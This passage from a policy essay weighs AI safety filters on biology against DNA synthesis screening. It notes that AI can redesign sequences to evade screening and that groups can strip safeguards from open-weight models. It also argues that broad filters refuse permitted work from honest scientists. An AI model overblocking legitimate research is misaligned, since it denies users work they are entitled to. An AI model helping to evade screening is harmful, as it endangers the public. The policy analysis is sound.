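AI may also weaken screening. Most systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. The rules also apply only in the US, while ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

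DNA specialists have also been more explicit than AI developers about what counts as success. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030, and they want ordering to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. The second target has no number, but it includes limiting the burden on honest users in the definition of success.

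### Buying time and burdening scientists

One conclusion is that filters are worth having because they allow time to build other defences. RAND warns that some of these will take years to build, and that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a period without them. Filters are already in use, and they can delay the public's unfiltered access to each new model's abilities while vetted scientists use the same abilities to develop vaccines and better detection.

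The delay is short compared with the work governments must do in that time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If open-weight models follow four months behind, similar abilities will be available without a filter in about March 2027, seven months before the DNA rules take full effect. The delay recurs with every new model, which makes it more valuable than a single four-month pause, but it helps only if governments use it. According to a Belfer Center report, outbreak detection is still too reactive and often identifies a threat after it has begun to spread.

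One could also conclude the opposite, that blocking mainly burdens honest users. A well-funded group can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, use a design tool or hire an expert, while a scientist who follows the rules has to accept a weaker answer or wait for approval. Preventing one catastrophe could still justify many interruptions, so this objection is strongest where attackers have good alternatives and blocking may not stop anyone.

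How far each conclusion holds depends on how broad the filter is. A filter on weapons instructions hinders people who may lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. A filter on research biology targets skilled people, who can most easily go elsewhere but can't get the newest model's extra ability there. A broad filter is therefore easiest to defend in the first months after a release. Once open-weight models have caught up, the developer needs better evidence to keep it.
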